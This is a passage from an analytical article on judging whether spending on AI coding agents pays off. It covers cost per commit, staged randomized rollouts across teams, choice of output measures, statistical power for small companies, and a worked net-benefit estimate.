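If that link were causal and every commit were worth the same, doubling a $1,000 monthly bill would add 10% to $15,000 of output, a gain of $1,500 for another $1,000. Doubling the bill again would add $1,650 of output for another $2,000. If only half of the extra commits led to finished work, even the first doubling would lose money.

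Tokens that produce no commit may still be useful. In a survey at JetBrains, technical staff used their agent for something other than writing code, such as research or planning, in 89% of the cases they described. Measuring cost per pull request treats all of that work as overhead. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using token counts for accounting at most, and judging the work by its results.

### How a company can measure its own terms

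A company can replace most of these borrowed numbers with its own by giving out access in stages. It randomly chooses which teams get the tool this quarter and which get it next quarter, then compares the two groups while the second waits. Random selection prevents adoption from simply following busy periods, as it may have in Chen and Stratton's study. Whole teams should start together, because a developer with the tool sends more work to the colleagues who review it.

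Few developers will now give up AI altogether, so a company should stage the rollout of the upgrade it is considering, such as a newer agent or a larger token budget. Comparing developers who have the upgrade with those still waiting for it measures the gain from the extra spending.

The company should choose one measure of output beforehand and keep its definition fixed. Finished issues, with an estimate of their size, are a better measure than commits or pull requests, because developers can produce more of those without doing more work. Differences between teams matter less if the company also compares each team with its own record from before the change, not only with the waiting teams.

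The percentage rise in finished work, g, already includes the effects of t, s, k and the time lost to reviews, so the formula simplifies to L × (g − later repair) − P. Teams can measure later repair by recording for six months which earlier change caused each fault and how long it took to fix. They also need these records for handwritten code, because only the difference in repair time counts.

Small companies will struggle to measure the gain g. If the quarterly output of similar teams varies with a standard deviation of 30%, comparing ten teams with ten others gives a margin of error of 26 percentage points. A company would need about 390 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6%, or about 100 if comparing each team with its own past halves the variation. A company with five teams would do better to consider whether the break-even hours are plausible for its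 kind of work, and check by timing a few dozen ordinary tasks with and without the tool.

Companies should track spending per team and over the same months as the output. Tracking it per person can encourage unnecessary use. Agarwal and colleagues mention a dashboard at Meta on which employees competed to use the most tokens, and minimum monthly spending targets at Salesforce. Shore advises companies in *Assessing AI Impact* (2026) to keep the evaluation of AI methods separate from the assessment of the people who use them.

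Suppose a large company does all this and finds that teams with a new agent finish 5% more work, with a confidence interval from −1% to 11%. Extra repairs take 1% of the year and the agent costs $3,000 per developer. The best estimate of the net benefit is $4,200 per developer a year, but the interval runs from a loss of $6,600 to a gain of $15,000. The company could reasonably keep the agent, leave the budget as it is and continue the comparison for another quarter.
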